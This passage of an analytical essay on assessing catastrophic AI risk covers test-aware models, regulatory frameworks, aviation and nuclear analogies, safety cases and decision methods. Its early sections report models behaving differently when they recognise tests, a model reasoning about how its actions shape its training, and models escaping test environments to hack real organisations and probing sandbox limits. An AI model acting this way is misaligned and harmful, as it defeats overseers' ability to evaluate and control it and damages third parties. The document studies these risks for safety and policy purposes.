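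More tests of the same kind reduce this epistemic uncertainty very slowly. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the system is test-aware would still be 2 percent. If a test-aware system recognised every test, clean results would raise that probability slightly, to 5.3 percent, because they would lower only the probability that the system is indifferent.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also push c below 1. Anthropic ran simulated hacking exercises in which its Claude models sometimes took severely harmful actions, such as breaking into an outside organisation's system. In every run where this happened, the model had described at least part of its situation as fake. Some models may therefore behave worse in a test than in use, and an assessor who doesn't know the direction of the bias cannot correct for it.

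### Reasoning about training

A system might also consider how its answers will affect its own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Højmark and Newman of the safety organisation Apollo Research report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally does this in ordinary behavioural tests that do not mention training. For example, it sometimes reasons that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. OpenAI describes similar reasoning in an internal model, which in some cases asked for its outputs to be left out of training.

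In Apollo's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model could use the same reasoning to keep goals its developers did not want, by behaving well until training ended. Developers would then see misbehaviour disappear during training and could wrongly conclude that its cause had gone too. The examples show that a model can do the necessary reasoning, but they are not evidence that GLM-5.3 has a harmful goal, and they do not show how common such goals are.

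### The test as an initiating event

A test can also cause harm directly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search this prompted, which found six test runs out of 141,006 in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The company found a seventh in August, in records that the first search had missed.

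The seven runs in the four cases mentioned earlier came from exercises in which a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target's computer. The models were wrongly told in their instructions that there was no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise.

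Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that would be a poor estimate of how often future incidents will happen. Four of the six were repeats of the same exercise against the same company, so they were not independent. The rate also depended on how often a test was both connected by mistake and hard or impossible to complete as intended. When Anthropic simulated an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. That isn't a real-world rate either, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

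In event-tree terms, the open connection was the initiating event. The next forks are whether the model realises that its target is real, whether it stops, and whether monitoring or safeguards stop it. Testers had turned off the safeguards that keep released models from hacking, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. If those safeguards stopped 99 percent of attempts, one test run without them would carry as much risk as 100 similar runs with them, and an assessment that started at release would miss that risk.

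Like the nine cyberattack scenarios, Barrett and Baum's fault tree left this scenario out. It includes a failure of containment, but only for an AI that is superintelligent or on its way there. An analyst could have found the scenario with other methods by looking in the right place. Wisakanto and colleagues' framework covers network access but leaves the assessor to identify the particular hazards. With a control diagram, an analyst would have seen the danger only if the diagram included the outside company that built the tests.

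Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release did not anticipate the incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that a company-wide security drive in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Others may still have listed the danger. The MIT repository, for example, could include an entry for accidents during testing. Williams and colleagues recognised in general terms that if an unreleased model can act on live systems during a test, the test can cause the harm it is supposed to predict.

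### New abilities, updates and strategic behaviour

The list of possible scenarios grows as models gain new abilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly identify the possible failures in advance. Leaving an internet connection open during a test is a harmless mistake if the model cannot hack, but in the same test environment it becomes an initiating event once a model can work on an attack for 10 to 34 hours, as the models did in these incidents.

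Model updates can raise or lower the frequencies of scenarios already on the list. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, severe harm occurred in 39 percent of runs with Claude Opus 4.8, 82 percent with Mythos 5 and 33 percent with Mythos 5.1.

A seemingly small training choice may have contributed to the high figure for Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for respecting limits, such as accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises behaved slightly worse in tests at the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common,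 which could eventually help developers predict such changes.

Strategic behaviour during assessment distorts the evidence for the scenario frequencies. A good new test can reveal that a model has gained an ability or become more reckless, but if the model behaves well because it recognises tests, a new test that it also recognises will only make the assessors more confident in the wrong answer. This problem could grow with ability, because a system that is better at causing harm may also be better at recognising tests.

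The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of new abilities and changing frequencies than of strategic behaviour. Anthropic found that the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and acted recklessly to complete the task. It found no attempt to hide this.

### Reassessment, better tests and evidence from inside

A defender of frequencies can reply that assessors can test each new version, vary the tests, and examine what happens inside the model, so they don't have to rely on one old set of tests.

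Frequent reassessment helps most with new abilities and updates. Anthropic has added exercises like the ones that went wrong to its standard tests. In other coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of a simulated test environment in about 60 percent of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. But a test before each release may not be enough. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because developers adjust a model's instructions after release. Højmark and Newman also want researchers to examine models throughout training, since a model could behave strategically before anyone tests the finished version.

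More realistic tests can make clean results much more informative. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at most 14 percent of the simulated records as tests, no more than 2.6 times the rate for real use. In the earlier example, a test-aware system that recognised 14 percent of the 1,000 tests would miss about 860, and its chance of passing all of those would be 0.02 percent. A clean result on all 1,000 would lower the probability that the system is of this kind from 5 percent to about 0.001 percent.

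That is the best support so far for the defender's reply, but it applies only to fairly common behaviour. A system that did something harmful in one unrecognised task in a million would pass the same 860 tests 99.9 percent of the time. More capable models may also notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

Realism is harder to achieve for agents, because they use tools and change files. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, so that the agent could not affect live systems. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past responses, a GPT-5.4-based judge could hardly do better than chance at telling simulated runs from real ones. Anthropic still expects gaps in its own tests, because a model might misbehave in so many situations.

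Evidence from inside a model could help even if the model recognises every test, but that evidence is currently weak. In July Anthropic took the models' written reasoning largely at face value and concluded that they had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that the models' statements did not support such a strong claim. Its analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity only "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified.

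Even an imperfect detector would be useful if assessors knew its error rates. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 60 percent of test-aware systems and 5 percent of harmless ones. If it raised no alarm after the original 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the system was test-aware would fall from 4.8 to 2.1 percent.

To measure those error rates, researchers need systems they know are harmful. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat for high scores. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the ordinary models the company tested did so. The simulation can therefore distinguish at least one kind of badly trained model from the ordinary ones. A model that cheats openly is easier to detect than one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so a detector's success with the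 first would not establish the 60 percent figure for the second.

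## What can decision-makers use where frequencies cannot be defended?

A developer that doesn't know how often its detector misses a test-aware model still has to decide whether to release the model, and regulators have to decide whether to allow it. Europe and California now have rules on how developers should assess the most serious risks, but neither requires them to state a frequency.

### What the rules require

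Developers of the most advanced models can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. They can choose another way to comply, but the duties are binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of its AI code of practice that covers systemic risks, agree to write scenarios for each risk, model them, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution or entirely verbal. One of the code's examples pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

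The company also decides what level of risk is acceptable. It defines risk tiers by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. It then adds a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. None of this requires it to estimate how many catastrophes a year it would accept.

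*California SB 53* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish how they set and assess their own thresholds for dangerous abilities.

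An accident that seriously injured 51 people could meet this definition, so it covers events far smaller than the catastrophes in most AI scenarios. It also leaves out a gradual loss of human influence, because that would not happen in a single incident. Only the word "material" indicates how likely the harm must be, and one company could reasonably interpret it as one chance in a hundred while another interprets it as one in a million.

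*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this flexibility as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to rules that might not work. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November 2026, announced recommendations that are not yet law. They include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown.

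### Why aviation can use a number

Aircraft designers work to a much more exact standard. The European rules for large aeroplanes, as the training company Sassofia (2024) summarises them, limit the average probability of each type of catastrophic failure to one in a billion (1 × 10⁻⁹) per flight hour. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

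The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure. The overall target is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 types of failure that could cause a fatal accident, each can have a hundredth of the total:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The limit therefore depends on knowing roughly how many scenarios there are. If the aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each could meet the limit and the total could still be ten times the target.

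No manufacturer could check the limit just by flying. The Jeffreys calculation used earlier for clean records requires 1.92 billion hours without a failure to give 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 640 years. Engineers can instead calculate the rate from parts that fail more often. Showing that a flight computer fails no more than once in 100,000 hours requires about 192,000 hours without a failure, which the same fleet flies in just over three weeks. If an aircraft has two such computers, needs only one, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

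This calculation works because the parts have service records, engineers know how they fit together, and the design changes slowly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a section on justifying the assumptions and data sources. The calculation also covers a limited range of events. In the definitions that Sassofia (2023) reproduces, the outside events that designers consider include lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage.

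Nuclear regulators also use numerical limits. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American limit for damage to a reactor's core as one in 10,000 reactor-years and describes the French one as stricter. If a government set a similar legal limit for AI, no inspector could disprove a company's claim to meet it, because nobody knows how many types of catastrophic failure to divide the limit among, and a language model has no parts with failure records.

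### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn, who shares Aven's view that probability should not define risk, wants experts to state how much they don't know. His example is a six-sided die with one star and two blanks visible and three faces hidden. *Belief* in a star is the share of faces known to have one, 1/6. *Plausibility* is the share that could have one, 4/6, because only the two blanks are ruled out. The difference, 3/6, is *ignorance*.

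For a catastrophe, Lohn uses three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. The probability is

p = C / (C + N)

Many different sets of numbers give the same probability. The concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study began with a median forecast of 25 percent, which could mean either of these:

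| What the expert might mean | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the odds, and they are one in four" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "I know almost nothing, and a quarter of it points to catastrophe" | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

A government would have little reason to pay for more research if it heard the first answer, but good reason if it heard the second. An interviewer can tell the two apart by asking just one more question, such as how plausible the catastrophe is.

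The answers could also change how people understand the 250-fold gap between the two groups in that study. Lohn shows that the sceptics' 0.1 percent and the concerned group's 25 percent are both compatible with a belief of 0.0005, with N = 0.4995 for the sceptics and N = 0.0015 for the concerned group. In that case, the groups would agree on how much evidence there is for a catastrophe but disagree on how much there is against it. Nobody asked the groups about this, so we don't know whether it is the case.

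The method runs into difficulty when analysts combine experts' judgments. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If they leave the rest of their belief uncommitted, the combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If they assign the rest of their belief to no catastrophe, their views conflict, and the result depends on how the analyst handles the conflict. Yager's rule treats it as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up what is left, which gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility. Lohn accepts that this variation in results is an important shortcoming.

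High plausibility is also a poor guide to action. Almost any danger that nobody understands has a plausibility close to 1, including dangers that call for opposite actions. A government might find it highly plausible that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe and equally plausible that a ban would cause one by leaving the technology to a hostile state. The two questions Lohn wants policymakers to ask, about the strength of the evidence for and against, are still worth asking. Asking them takes little effort and helps identify forecasts that have almost no evidence behind them.

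### Intervals and bands

A simpler way to admit ignorance is to give a lowest and a highest probability without claiming which values in between are more likely. This can be enough for a decision if the whole interval lies on one side of a limit. If experts put the frequency of an engineered pandemic between 0.00003 and 0.03 a year, it is below a limit of 0.05 and above a limit of 0.00001, whatever its exact value.

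Intervals widen quickly as an assessor combines them. If an attack has three steps, and each has a probability of success between 0.01 and 0.1, the probability that all three succeed is between 0.000001 and 0.001. The tenfold uncertainty in each step becomes a thousandfold uncertainty in the result. An interval that wide will straddle many of the limits a government might set. Experts also have to judge where the ends of each interval are, which may be no easier than judging the middle.

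Assessors who use order-of-magnitude bands choose from a fixed set of intervals. In an example from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, one likelihood band runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ a year at one site, and one severity band from 1 to 10 deaths or the equivalent in injuries. Wisakanto and colleagues' likelihood levels for AI work in much the same way. Some experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when the data were so poor. Others suggested that combining many weak pieces of evidence could at least give the right order of magnitude.

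Bands are quick to use and don't look more precise than they are, but they can hide large differences. The expected toll is 0.00001 deaths a year (10⁻⁵ × 1) at one corner of the Ministry of Defence's example and 0.001 (10⁻⁴ × 10) at the opposite corner, so two risks that differ by a factor of 100 get the same rating. Conversely, the pandemic estimate spans four bands. The form should allow assessors to tick all four, because ticking only one leaves out the uncertainty.

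### Leaving out the frequency of attack

Nuclear security regulators concentrate on whether an attack would succeed, so nobody has to estimate how often one will happen. The regulators describe an attacker, called the design basis threat, and require plants to be able to defeat that attacker "with high assurance", in the NRC's words. The NRC has had such a rule since 1979.

The public version of the American rule, in the eCFR, describes a determined violent assault, attack by stealth, and deception. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), the details are in non-public documents on the adversary's characteristics. There is good reason for this secrecy, because an attacker who knew exactly what a plant could withstand would know how much force was needed to overcome it.

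The European code has something similar for the theft of AI models. Each company must name the attackers its security should stop, including outsiders and its own staff. A regulator could extend the idea to misuse. It might specify five people with graduate training in biology, $200,000 and a year to work. The developer would then have to hire testers who match that description and show that the testers cannot get dangerous help from the model.

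A developer could even treat its own model as the attacker, assuming that the model has a harmful aim and asking whether the safeguards would hold. The developer would not have to estimate how likely that aim is, but testers would still need a model that tries as hard to get past the safeguards in a test as it would in use.

But somebody has to choose which attacker to plan for, and that choice implies a judgement about frequency. A regulator who plans for five attackers and not fifty presumably thinks fifty are too unlikely to justify the cost. A plant or company that meets the standard may also be unable to stop a slightly stronger attacker. The NRC regularly reviews the threat it plans for, and an AI regulator would have to do so more often, since a new model can let five people do what used to take fifty.

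Insurers use prescribed scenarios to study the damage an event would cause. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has required insurers for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The government would specify an event, such as a faulty update to a widely used AI model that stops 10,000 businesses from working for a week. Each insurer would then work out what it would have to pay. If one insurer had $2 billion in reserve and owed $3 billion, the government would have found a weakness without needing to know how likely the event was.

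That gives the size of a loss, but the insurer still needs a frequency to set a premium. A $40 billion loss costs an average of $400 million a year if it happens once a century, and $4 million a year if it happens once in 10,000 years. The exercise also covers only insured losses. It would work well for a failure of computer networks, less well for a pandemic, and not at all for extinction, because nobody could make a claim afterward.

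### Firm guarantees for the worst outcomes

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees. In aviation, designers must meet the limit of one in a billion and also make sure that the aircraft survives the failure of any single part during a flight. The second requirement applies even if a manufacturer calculates that a valve will fail only once in 10 billion hours.

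Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, with guarantees against outcomes that society finds unacceptable and probabilities for everything else. In one version of their proposal, developers would model the risks, independent experts would check the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

Nobody can yet guarantee what a large language model will do, because nobody designed its internal workings. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that people can prove are safe. Until that research succeeds, it is easier to guarantee something about the model's surroundings. For instance, a laboratory could build a DNA synthesis machine that physically cannot start until a person turns a key.

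Such a guarantee covers only what it states, so the model might still persuade the person to turn the key, or use another laboratory. The guarantee also assumes that people have built the system as designed. In the hacking exercises of 2026, Claude's instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. A proof that an isolated model is harmless would not have helped, because the model was not isolated.

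### Several models at once

Risk assessors can also build several models with different assumptions and compare the results, as weather forecasters do. Most of the experts at the workshop expected to need more than one model. Jackson and colleagues describe Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted and then combines the forecasts.

Suppose three models of AI-aided attacks on power grids put the frequency of a major blackout at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.05 a year. The disagreement is useful because analysts can look for the assumption that causes it. Perhaps attackers learn from failed attempts only in the third model. If so, research on how attackers learn would help more than better data on anything the models agree about.

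Averaging the three models' estimates is harder to justify, because the result depends on how the models are weighted. With equal weights the average is 0.017, nearly all of it from the third model. If that model gets 10 percent of the weight and the other two share the rest, the average is 0.0055. Weather forecasters can work out weights from thousands of past forecasts, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to test these models against, so the weights are also guesses. Agreement between the models can also mislead if their scenarios come from the same papers.

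### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company argues that its system is safe enough for a particular use and supports each step with evidence. British nuclear regulators rely on safety cases more than on numerical limits. Behrens and Özcan write that a plant's operator must set out the hazards and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonable. The operator can stop there only if it shows that the cost of reducing them further would be out of proportion to the benefit.

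An AI developer might argue that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon because it lacks the necessary virology knowledge. The evidence would be the model's test scores, along with reasons to think that they reflect its current abilities and that no simple modification would make it more capable. An STPA could suggest other ways the argument could fail. The European code requires something similar. Companies must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Naming these conditions is valuable because a regulator can watch for them.

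A safety case can be persuasive but wrong. The company that writes it usually wants to release the product, so it has a reason to look harder for supporting evidence than for gaps. Small doubts also add up. If an argument has five necessary steps, each independently 95 percent likely to be sound, the chance that all five are sound is only 77 percent.

Touzet and colleagues object to replacing risk models with safety cases, because companies don't write safety cases to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely harm is. They would use risk models as part of the evidence. This seems right where defensible numbers exist. Where they don't, a safety case at least shows a reviewer which step of the argument to challenge, unlike a bare figure such as "one in a million".

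### Acceptable results in many futures

Decision-makers can also look for an option that turns out tolerably in every scenario they have listed, rather than the one that is best on average. Suppose a company has three options for a new model. The table gives invented net benefits to society for each, in billions of dollars.

| Option | Little misuse | Widespread criminal misuse | The model has a harmful aim | Largest regret |
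|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | +10 | −60 | −200 | 200 |
| Keep it on company servers | +8 | −2 | −8 | 8 |
| Do not deploy it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Decision-makers can compare the options without estimating how likely each future is. If society can tolerate a loss of up to $10 billion, publishing the weights exceeds that limit in two of the three futures, while the other two options stay within it in all three. The last column gives each option's largest shortfall from the best option in the same future. By that measure, the company should keep the model on its own servers.

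But the answer depends heavily on which futures are on the list. If we add one in which the model escapes from the company's servers soon after deployment, at a cost of $500 billion, then keeping it on the servers has a largest regret of $500 billion, and the best option is not to deploy it. Adding this future reverses the decision whether the escape has a probability of 10 percent or one in a trillion. Somebody therefore has to judge which futures are likely enough to include, so that the decision doesn't depend on absurd ones.

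### Does every decision imply a probability?

A defender of probability can use this example to argue that the alternatives only hide the numbers. Suppose the only futures are the first one, with little misuse, and the escape. The average benefit of deploying the model on company servers is zero when

8 × (1 − p) = 500 × p

which gives p = 8/508, or about 1.6 percent. A company that goes by averages and deploys the model is acting as though the probability of escape is below 1.6 percent. If it holds the model back, it is acting as though the probability is higher. It may refuse to name a number, but it cannot avoid choosing a side.

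Declining to act is harder for a government than for someone betting on Lohn's die. A bettor guided by belief and plausibility might pay up to 17 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a star comes up, and sell one for no less than 67 cents. Between those prices, the bettor can decline to trade. A government that declines to regulate has still made a decision that will affect people.

Working out the implied probability also helps to catch inconsistencies. If a government turns down a safeguard that costs $100 million a year and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, it is acting as though the yearly probability is below 0.01 percent. Ministers who see that figure may realise they think the probability is higher.

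However, a decision shows only whether the company treats the probability as above or below 1.6 percent, so an interval is enough if it lies entirely on one side. An expert who is sure that the probability is between 0.01 and 1 percent can recommend deployment without choosing a value. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each part of the interval only if it includes values on both sides of 1.6 percent, as an interval from 0.1 to 10 percent does.

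An observer also cannot work out a company's beliefs from its decision alone. A company that thinks the probability is 0.5 percent may still hold the model back because it gives a huge loss more weight than an expected-value calculation would. A probability that is good enough for the decision-maker may also be useless to everyone else. If a company releases a model because its chief executive puts the risk at 1 percent, a regulator has nothing to check. The other methods give outsiders something to examine, such as a named attacker, a step in an argument or a list of futures. Even the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Lohn describes as a frequent critic of belief and plausibility, agrees that they "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

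### Matching the estimate to the decision

Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model, such as one that gives only a lower bound, can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. The table applies this to the methods above.

| Decision | What the estimate has to show | Methods that can supply it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking safeguards | Which one reduces the risk more, even if the total is unknown | Several models that agree on the order; order-of-magnitude bands | A ranking from one model that changes with its assumptions |
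| Setting a limit | The most risk that society will accept, in a form that inspectors can check | An upper bound on frequency where there are data; a design basis threat where attackers choose | A lower bound, or a best estimate with no margin |
| Approving a release | That this model, with its safeguards, stays within the limit, and what would change that | A safety case that includes upper bounds, with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes | Test scores alone |
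| Preparing for the damage | How much harm a particular event would do | Prescribed scenarios, as in terrorism insurance | A frequency without a measure of harm |
| Paying for research | How much of the uncertainty is ignorance | Belief and plausibility; a frequency distribution | A single probability |
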